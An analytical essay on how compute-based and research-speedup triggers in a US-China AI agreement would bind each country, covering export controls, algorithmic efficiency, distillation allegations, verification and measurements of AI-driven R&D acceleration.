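Supporters of a compute trigger have to answer the objection that it would be unfair to the United States. A limit matters only if it is lower than what a country would otherwise do, and export controls already hold down the size of Chinese training runs. American laboratories have already passed 10^26, so a shared trigger at that level would impose a new limit on them while forbidding nothing that a Chinese laboratory is known to have done.

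The argument is right about the near future, but it treats a national shortage of chips as if it were a ceiling on each run. At 10^15 useful operations a second for each H100, a three-month run needs the following number of chips:

| Size of run | H100s needed for three months |
|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 (largest firm Chinese figure) | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | 13,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 63,000 |
| 10^27 | 127,000 |

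On SemiAnalysis's figure, little more than 1% of the smuggled chips could do a 10^26 FLOP run. Huawei's chips could do it too. If each delivered only a third as many useful operations as an H100, the run would need about 38,000 of them, or a fifth of the output that Kessler thought possible in 2025. The 13,000 H100s needed for the same run would cost about $400 million at 2025 prices, which is not prohibitive. China would have enough chips even if real utilisation were half what these estimates assume.

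Chinese developers need chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as for large training runs, and several companies compete for the same supply. Export controls make each chip more valuable for these other uses, so a Chinese company gives up more work to do a single huge run than an American company would. Smuggled chips are hard to pool for such a run because they arrive in batches and end up with many owners, while the run needs thousands of chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a reason to get more from each operation.

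Beijing could change this by ordering companies to pool their chips. If pooling made the largest Chinese run k times bigger, the binding gap would shrink by ln(k)/g. With fivefold annual growth, a fourfold increase would raise that run from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and shorten the gap by about ten months. Pooling gives this gain only once, and other laboratories could not use those chips during the run. American companies could also pool their chips.

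A trigger at 10^26 would still burden China, because it would attach obligations to a national project that China could begin now. The burden would be lighter than the one on American companies, whose ordinary next models would exceed the limit. Under individual activation, China would also have a reason to leave its chips scattered, since it could avoid obligations by keeping each run small.

An agreement would have to specify which country a training run on rented chips abroad counts toward. If it counts runs by territory, a Beijing-based company's run in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia, and China could stay below the trigger indefinitely by training abroad. BIS instead looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS has required licences on this basis since 2023 for exports of advanced chips to Chinese-owned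 companies outside China. An agreement could use the same test, though runs by American subsidiaries abroad would then count toward the United States.

The November rule may make such runs rarer. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train at home and run finished models for users (inference) in foreign data centres. That would make sense under the rule, because a company can divide inference among small, separate sites that each stay below the threshold. Training at home would make clear which country a run belongs to, but foreign inspectors would need Beijing's permission to see the run.

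### Three cases

Export controls affect the formula through China's starting point, m(0), and its growth rate, g. When the two countries grow at different rates, the binding gap is

ln(L/m_C)/g_C − ln(L/m_U)/g_U

where the subscripts stand for China and the United States. The cases below start from each country's largest known run, and the American figure grows fivefold a year throughout. It would reach 10^27 in 5 months and 10^28 in 22. The Chinese growth rates are assumptions, chosen to show how far the controls could move the answer.

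In the scenario where the controls hold, Congress passes the three bills, the rental rule works and smuggling slows. Chinese runs then grow threefold a year, the low end of the estimate for Moonshot's growth between its last two major models.

If the controls loosen, Nvidia resumes sales and Chinese companies receive enough chips to make their largest run four times bigger. The new chips take six months to install, and the largest run otherwise grows fivefold a year. Making a single run four times bigger takes only about 10,000 more H200s, but a laboratory that used a tenth of its chips for its largest run would have to buy about 100,000 to keep that share the same, at a cost of about $3 billion.

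If **Chinese production catches up**, domestic factories supply enough good chips for Chinese training runs to grow tenfold a year, twice as fast as American ones.

| Case | China reaches 10^26 after | Binding gap at 10^27 | Binding gap at 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow fivefold a year | 10 months | 22 months | 22 months |
| Controls hold | 15 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| Controls loosen | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
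| Chinese production catches up | 7 months | 14 months | 9 months |

The United States crosses the trigger first in every case. China would catch up only in the last case, after more than four years, when each country's largest run would use about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Few people would propose a trigger that high for the start of research automation, and neither growth rate is likely to last that long.

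Under individual activation, tighter export controls have a drawback for Washington because they lengthen the period in which only American laboratories are bound. With a trigger at 10^27, that period grows from 22 months to 35. Chinese laboratories could do less in that time because they would have fewer chips, but they would be legally free to use all of them. Selling chips to China would bring it under the agreement sooner but also give it more computing power before then.

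Chinese manufacturing matters more for a high trigger than for a low one, because new factories take years to build and improve. Tenfold growth is therefore unlikely to begin at once. If China grew fivefold a year for the next two years and tenfold after that, the gap at 10^27 would be 21 months, almost the same as with no catch-up. At 10^28 it would be 16 months. This makes the MATCH Act most relevant to a high trigger, while smuggling, rentals and direct sales matter more for a low one.

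The controls tightened in late 2026, but American policy has changed direction several times since 2022, so any of the three cases could be temporary. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales that began now would end in mid-2028. If Chinese runs grew threefold a year until then, and sales after the ban brought the same fourfold jump following the same six months of installation, China would reach 10^27 about two years from now. The gap would be about 19 months, slightly shorter than if both countries had kept growing at today's assumed rate.

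### A lead for safety, or containment

One argument for export controls is that they give the United States time. If China is well behind, American laboratories can slow down to test their models, or accept an agreement that binds them first, without being overtaken straight away. On this view, export controls support a compute trigger by making it safe for the leading country to stop.

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months in capability, so the lead from export controls is shorter than the 22 months that the compute figures suggest. An American laboratory that paused for a year, believing it was almost two years ahead, would probably lose its lead. The rules also don't require laboratories to spend the time on safety. The conditions for selling an H200 concern American supply, the buyer's customers and the chip's performance.

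To Beijing, the same measures look like containment. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on the controls, describes them as part of an effort to limit China's ability to develop and deploy frontier models for both military and civilian purposes. The American government usually gives a narrower justification, that China's military should not benefit. When Congress moved in July to add the three bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The 25% payment on H200 sales makes the security argument harder to believe, since it suggests that the United States will relax at least some of the restrictions in exchange for money.

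A government that sees the controls this way has good reason to distrust a rule based on compute, even one that would bind the United States first, because compute is the one resource whose supply its rival is trying to restrict. A permanent cap might also keep China from ever using the chips it is now learning to make.

China would find inspection even harder to accept. To check a compute trigger, inspectors need to know where the chips are and who operates them. An honest Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips, and American investigators could use their serial numbers to trace the sellers and close the smuggling routes. The Chip Security Act would add to China's suspicion, because location tracking that could help verify an agreement would begin as a tool for enforcing export controls. Negotiators could promise not to prosecute anyone over declared chips, or give the data only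 to an international body that keeps it from both governments' enforcement agencies. Without some such protection, China would have a strong incentive to leave smuggled chips out of its count, and it would be recorded as crossing the trigger later than it actually did.

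## Can more efficient algorithms keep a country under a compute trigger?

A country can stay below a compute trigger without breaking the agreement, as it would by hiding chips, if it gets more capability out of each operation. Models trained below a fixed threshold keep improving, and within a few years they match the first models to cross it. But a country that limits the size of its runs to avoid the trigger falls behind a rival that uses the same methods in bigger runs. China also has no clear advantage in efficiency. Depending on the assumptions, public data suggest its developers are anywhere from half as efficient as American ones to four times as efficient, and copying from American models could explain much of any advantage.

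### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed capability. If a new method reaches an old model's test scores with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency. After that doubling, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP still counts as 5 × 10^25 under a compute trigger, but its effective compute is 10^26, because the old method would have needed that much to do as well.

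*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the yearly growth of effective compute into factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending on them and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Their product is a little over 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. A FLOP count includes the growth from chips and spending but not the growth from algorithms.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, argues that the word "algorithmic" is misleading. Ho thinks much of the gain in efficiency comes from better training data, including text written by other models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart but have broadly similar designs. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, which seems far too much for the few design changes to explain. An inspector who searched a laboratory's code for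 new algorithms would miss the gains that came from better data.

### How fast efficiency improves

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it, and plot how the least compute needed falls over time. Few developers publish their training compute, so a trend may depend on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A trend based on those two models alone would imply a fivefold gain in a month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year.

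Other researchers fit an equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many tests into one capability score, C, and relates it to training compute, F. In simplified form:

C = k·log(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute alone. The paper estimates it from models such as Meta's Llama family, whose developers used one recipe at several sizes. The term b captures the capability that compute does not explain, and its rise among the leading models gives a rate of about ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to 40-fold. The result depends heavily on k, because a smaller k makes the same rise in b equivalent to more compute. Llama 3.1 gives a much smaller k than the earlier Llamas.

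Policy papers most often cite an old estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used the estimate in October 2026, but the study's data end before developers began relying on long reinforcement learning after pre-training.

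Newer estimates disagree widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed, which excludes gains from better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and he warns that his guess might change from day to day. The highest estimate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which averages the trends at different capability levels using weights that its author chose subjectively. Ho's list of estimates gives the median trend as 16×.

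Many of these studies can't show whether one country is ahead. Ho concedes that his statistical model wrongly assumed every laboratory was equally efficient on any given date, and that correcting this might reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as one-ninth of its original value.

The falling price of using a model is a poor substitute for any of these figures. Prices for a fixed capability have dropped between 9× and 900× a year, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes, partly because chips and profit margins changed. Developers also train small models for longer than they need to, so that the finished model is cheap to run. Cutting the running cost tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. A model that is cheap to use may therefore be further over a compute trigger than an expensive one.

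### How a fixed line ages

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year. A model that takes C operations today will fit under a lower limit L after

t = ln(C/L)/ln(a)

With a threefold fall each year, what took 10^27 FLOP fits under 10^26 after 2.1 years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Time until 10^27 fits under 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 4.9 years |
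| 3× | rounded 2024 estimate | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 1 year |
| 60× | MIRI | 7 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Seventeen months later, reaching the same capability should take about 10^26 FLOP if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 2 × 10^25 if it grows tenfold. ByteDance has already used more than the lower amount for Doubao-pro. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, in which case matching it would take even less compute. But so far developers have used better methods to build better models, and the largest runs have kept growing about fivefold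 a year. Being able to match an old American model with less compute would therefore delay China's crossing only if someone deliberately kept the runs small.

How far a country falls behind by staying below the trigger depends on the obligation. Suppose crossing the trigger only brings inspections, so American runs keep growing fivefold a year while China stops at the line, and efficiency grows threefold a year in both countries. American effective compute then grows 15-fold a year and Chinese only threefold. For each year it stays below the line, China falls another ln(5)/ln(15) years behind, or about seven months. With tenfold efficiency growth, it falls about five months behind. If the obligation instead forbids larger American runs, China can stop just below the line and lose nothing relative to the United States. Under individual activation, a stricter obligation therefore gives a country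 more reason to stay below the trigger.

### Are Chinese runs more efficient?

If tests measure capability fairly, a capability lag shorter than the compute lag suggests that Chinese developers get more capability from each operation. Four numbers are enough to calculate the size of this advantage.

Suppose the largest American run uses five times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows threefold a year, and China is six months behind in capability. Effective compute at the American frontier then grows 12-fold a year, so a six-month lag is a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Since China is behind by a factor of 3.5 in effective compute but 5 in actual compute, its runs must be 5/3.5, or about 1.4, times as efficient as American runs of the same date.

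In general, for a compute ratio R, yearly growth factors c for compute and a for efficiency, and a capability lag of d years:

relative Chinese efficiency = R/(c·a)^d

The next table uses fivefold compute growth and a seven-month lag, close to the recent average.

| US run as a multiple of China's | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
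| 20 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The faster algorithms improve, the less impressive it is for a Chinese laboratory to match an older American model. If efficiency grows tenfold a year everywhere, the laboratory can match a seven-month-old model with much less compute than the original took, and without special skill.

The ratio of 20 compares the largest known runs, which did not necessarily produce the best models. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute, or roughly 10^26 FLOP, which is only four times the Doubao-pro figure. Epoch AI suspects that Doubao-pro was inefficient too. Comparing the runs behind each country's best models might eliminate the apparent Chinese advantage, but the compute figures for those runs are mostly secret or speculative.

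Unreleased American models would have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions two, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, that the general public cannot use. If the best private American models are three months ahead of the public ones, the real lag is ten months, and the 4.1 in the table falls to 2.1. Any unreleased Chinese models would have the opposite effect.

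Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. DeepSeek trained a much smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model on outputs from its R1. The small model scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. Judging by the mathematics test alone would make the gain in efficiency look enormous. Research automation involves broader work than either test covers, so the seven-month lag may be too short for a trigger based on it.

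### What Chinese laboratories have invented

Chinese companies describe real efficiency improvements. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April, listed several. DeepSeek has designed a form of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, that needs less compute, and Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot has its own version for very long texts. Alibaba and Moonshot store model parameters as 4-bit numbers. Chan argues that American companies pursue efficiency gains too, but that Chinese companies do so out of necessity. But many of these gains apply mainly to running a finished model, so they do little to keep a training run under a trigger.

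Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3, quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, says that a new architecture and better data and training recipes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Huang Zhenxin, the company's head of enterprise business, told reporters that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, halves the cost of reaching a given performance. He attributed K3's performance to these inventions and denied that Moonshot had copied existing models.

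Both claims come from the company, and even if true, they do not show a Chinese lead. K2 and K3 came out about a year apart, and a 2.5× gain in a year is slightly slower than the old estimate for the whole field. Moonshot seems to have kept up with the rest of the field using fewer chips, which is impressive but does not give China a growing advantage.

### Borrowing

American companies and officials point to distillation instead. On July 22, 2026, days after K3's release, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Several AI researchers called the accusation political and said it lacked evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that by the American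 account the company had trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release and K3's. The timing is a good argument against distillation from Fable, but Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

Anthropic published more detail in September. It attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It attributed smaller campaigns to Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, and to Xiaomi. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results in its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build training environments and study model architectures, so a Chinese company was using an American model for some of its AI research. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its attributions.

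The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese firms of distillation on an industrial scale, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was a neutral technique in common use and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

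Even if every allegation is true, it is unclear how much the copying helped. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would come to 115 billion tokens, so it had plenty of material for the later stages of training. But K3 came out in mid-July, too soon to benefit from all of it. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold reduction would lower the table's highest estimate of Chinese efficiency from 4.1 to 1.4.

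Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little to K3, and Chan argues that it does not fully explain Chinese progress. Both point to the quality of the published research. Chinese developers may well be both inventing and copying. Which helps more makes no difference to when China crosses a compute trigger, but it affects how long China could rely on efficiency afterwards, because copying gives a developer little once it has caught up with the model it copies.

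### Who gains from better methods

A shortage of chips plausibly helps China find more efficient algorithms. A laboratory with few chips has to look for savings, and it can risk an unproven method because a failed run wastes less compute than it would at American scale. Chinese companies have also had fewer users to serve, so they can put a larger share of their chips into training. Developing new methods may not take many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents.

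The other half took more compute, and a method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. Laboratories therefore use most of their compute for experiments, and American laboratories have far more of it. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Interconnects joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s to use.

Some methods also save more compute as runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If a future method improved at that rate with scale, a run 20 times larger would gain about 3.5 times more from it, and the American lead in effective compute would be 70-fold instead of 20-fold. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so nobody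 knows whether the pattern holds at the size of today's runs.

The larger American laboratories probably gain more than Chinese ones, because they can use methods from Chinese papers in bigger runs while publishing less themselves. The attention method in Kimi K3 grew out of academic work from 2024, and Nvidia's recent models use a related design. Ideas that spread this quickly raise capability in both countries without changing the gap between them much.

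### Lowering the line

If better methods make a fixed line obsolete, the agreement could lower the line every year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a government has to do this once a dangerous model fits under the threshold. If the line falls by a factor of *a* each year while runs grow by a factor of *c*, the binding gap becomes ln(*R*)/ln(*c*·*a*), which is shorter than it would be with a fixed line.

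The next table starts from 10^27 FLOP and the largest known runs, growing fivefold a year.

| Trigger | US crosses after | China crosses after | Binding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 months | 27 months | 22 months |
| Falls 3× a year | 3 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| Falls 10× a year | 2 months | 11 months | 9 months |

A threshold that falls over time would bind American companies two or three months sooner than a fixed one, and Chinese companies 11 to 16 months sooner. Washington should favor this, since American laboratories would spend less time as the only ones bound. Beijing could object that a falling threshold takes away the benefit of algorithmic efficiency, the one resource that export controls do not restrict. The falling threshold would also bind smaller companies and universities in both countries that never came near the original one.

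Negotiators would have to agree on how fast algorithms become more efficient, and estimates range from 1.6× to 60× a year. If they set the rate at 10× and the true figure was 3×, the trigger would be 11 times too low after two years, and the opposite mistake would make it 11 times too high. Regular reviews would help, but each government would argue for the estimate that suited it. A separate trigger for each country, based on its measured efficiency, would give developers a reason to hide their best methods.

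Inspection gets harder as the compute trigger is lowered, because fewer chips are needed to reach it. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 13,000 H100s. After two years, the same capability would take about 1,400 if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and about 130 if they became ten times as efficient. Barnett warns that controls on compute would eventually fail, for example if one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. A single H100 does about 3 × 10^22 useful operations in a year. In a year of running, it could match today's 10^26 FLOP run after about seven years of threefold annual gains or three and a half years of tenfold gains, if either rate lasted.

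### Restricting the research

Barnett concludes that governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months. MIRI's draft agreement already includes such restrictions, and Scher examines how inspectors could verify them. His 28 possible measures include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors stationed inside companies, automated code review, and tests for capability gains that a developer cannot explain.

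An experiment on eight H100s is too small to detect reliably. Large validation runs are easier to find, and perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could concentrate on those runs and people. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative.

American companies would have to abandon more research because they do more of it, but the restriction would be harder for China to accept. With methods frozen and export controls in place, China would have no way to make up for its shortage of chips, while American laboratories would keep any unpublished methods. Scher's list includes review of research before publication and limits on the spread of algorithms. These would most affect Chinese laboratories, which often release their models with detailed technical reports. Beijing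 could reasonably ask for more chips or access to American methods in exchange.

Governments would also have to introduce research restrictions before a trigger for AI research automation takes effect, because the restrictions would become hardest to enforce at that point. As Barnett points out, rules aimed at human researchers become much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves, since a developer can copy and hide an AI system more easily than a staff of scientists.

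## Which country would a trigger on measured research speedup bind first?

A trigger on research speedup would probably bind the United States first, and the higher the trigger, the longer China would take to follow. The best-studied American company, Anthropic, already seems to be progressing 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. A laboratory that is short of chips gains less from the same AI because its researchers spend more of their time waiting for experiments. In a simple model, such a laboratory never reaches a speedup of 3. But the estimates for Anthropic are so uncertain that its speedup could be above or below a trigger of 2.

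### What the ratio compares

Because research speedup is a ratio between two rates of progress, one with AI assistance and one without, an agreement would have to say which progress it counts. AI assistants mainly speed up gains in algorithmic efficiency, not the growth of training compute. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and AI then doubles the pace of the efficiency gains, so that they become ninefold. Counting efficiency alone, the speedup is 2. Counting all growth in effective compute, it is

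ln(5 × 9)/ln(5 × 3) = 1.4

Faster coding is different from faster research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. The 80% share doesn't show how much time, if any, Claude saved the engineers. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. More code also needs more checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at the company. METR's *Notes* include a finding that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

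Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the extra code might be worth. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas makes eight times the code worth √8, or 2.8, times the output per researcher. Other assumptions about how far code can replace other work barely change this. If Claude's code is also wordier than a person's, the figure may fall to about 2. Research needs compute as well as people, so the effect on the whole laboratory is smaller:

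research speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55

The exponent is an estimate by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. It reduces 2.8 to 1.8, so a laboratory needs researchers who work 3.5 times as fast to reach a speedup of 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

| Measure at Anthropic, spring 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 |
| Staff members' estimate of their own output | 4 |
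| Output per researcher, in Kwa's model | 2.8 |
| Research speedup, in Kwa's model | 1.8 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, counts the growth of training compute as part of progress, so doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup from researchers. Efficiency gains must come two to three times as fast, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast if labour and experiments matter equally. Because each gain is harder to find than the last, Cotra thinks the figure may be about ten after several months of rapid progress. A trigger at 2 could therefore mean researchers working 3.5 or ten times as fast, depending on a definition that few people outside the field would notice.

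### Taking the AI away

The most direct way to find out what people would do without AI is to take it away at random. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

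The first trial used tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

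The more AI helps, the fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials that compare work with and without AI will work less well as research automation approaches. An agreement could require laboratories to run these trials, but this would slow part of their staff for months. Trials of single tasks would also miss much of what matters, because an engineer can finish every task sooner without the laboratory making more discoveries.

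### Asking the staff

Surveys are easier to run, but people judge their own speed badly. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) judged such a survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised the questions of what staff had been asked and how long they had spent answering. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.6.

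One problem is that speed and value differ. METR (2026) asked about them separately when it surveyed people about their use of AI, because AI can quickly do extra tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened otherwise, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

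### Working back from the pace of progress

Inspectors could instead measure how fast a laboratory's models improve, then estimate how much of any acceleration is due to AI. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records.

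METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

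That guess matters because progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI automating research. Epoch AI found a speedup in three of four capability measures since 2023, and it seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models have improved two to three times as fast as others. A new training method can speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to inventing it.

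The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate how much AI itself has contributed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They attribute to AI 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9 times that rate, or about 0.7. Strictly, though, research speedup compares the present pace with what the same staff would achieve today without AI. The other 20% of the rise would have brought their pace to 1.18 without AI, so the speedup is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. If AI caused only half of the rise, the speedup would be about 1.3.

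Even specialists did not expect a number this high. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November below 4%. Negotiators who chose a trigger level in August, thinking it was years away, could have found in November that an American company had already crossed it.

Lifland and colleagues also consider a case in which the ratio was 1.2 in May. At that rate of growth, the United States would reach 2 in two or three months and 3 in five to ten months. The shorter times assume that the part of the ratio above 1 grows exponentially, and the longer ones assume that the whole ratio does. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that a trigger at 2 would give American companies very little time.

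All of these measurements come from American companies. The efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for Kimi K3 gives no sign of acceleration, but it covers only training and doesn't show what Moonshot's staff would have achieved without AI. Alibaba's alleged use of Claude for AI research suggests that Chinese laboratories also have AI assistance, but not how much time it saves them. Any estimate of the gap between the two countries therefore depends on assumptions about China.

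### Waiting for experiments

The most important assumption is how many chips each laboratory has. A research project might take 100 days without AI, including 20 spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, the other 80 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 days, a speedup of 3.6. In a laboratory with fewer chips, waiting might take 40 of the 100 days. The other 60 shrink to 6, so the project takes 46 days, a speedup of only 2.2. A trigger set at a speedup of 3 would bind only the first laboratory, even though both use the same model.

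This is Amdahl's law again. If waiting takes a share w of the original time and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

research speedup = 1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

The ratio stays below 1/w however large s becomes. This limit is 5 for the first laboratory and 2.5 for the second, so no AI assistant would take the second laboratory past a trigger set at 3.

The shares of 20% and 40% are illustrations. The United States has perhaps five times as much AI computing power as China, but waiting time depends on chips per researcher, and a small laboratory may have as many per researcher as a big one. Moonshot's researchers were surprised at how many chips an OpenAI researcher might have, which suggests that Moonshot has fewer per researcher than OpenAI.

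The next table assumes that the United States has the first laboratory and China the second, and that s doubles every six months in both. Anthropic's staff report faster growth, from about 4 in March to about 12 in the informal reports that Cotra cites, though such reports are probably too high. One column assumes that both countries use equally good models, and the other assumes that Chinese models are seven months behind, which is the recent average lag.

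| Trigger | s needed in the US | s needed in China | Gap with equal models | Gap with Chinese models 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 2.7 | 6 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2.4 | 3.7 | 36 | 20 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 6 | impossible | China never crosses | China never crosses |

Raising a compute trigger delays its effect on both countries equally if their compute grows at the same rate. Raising a speedup trigger delays its effect on China much more. Under individual activation, a trigger set at a speedup of 3 could bind American companies indefinitely without ever binding Chinese ones. Export controls would widen this gap because they make Chinese companies wait longer for experiments.

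Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula gives a very different answer. The speedup depends only on how much faster the researchers work, so researchers who work ten times faster produce a speedup of 3.5 in any laboratory, however few chips it has. Both laboratories would cross a trigger at 3 together if they had the same model. The results differ because the Amdahl calculation keeps the number of experiments fixed, while Cobb-Douglas allows researchers to replace some experiments with other work, such as better thinking.

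The second view has some merit, because AI could help researchers choose better experiments, predict results or stop hopeless runs early. If it cut the experiments needed by a third, the laboratory with few chips would wait about 27 days instead of 40 and reach a speedup of 3 after all. Cutting them by half would raise the speedup to 3.8. A country with few chips has the most to gain from this because its laboratories spend the most time waiting for experiments.

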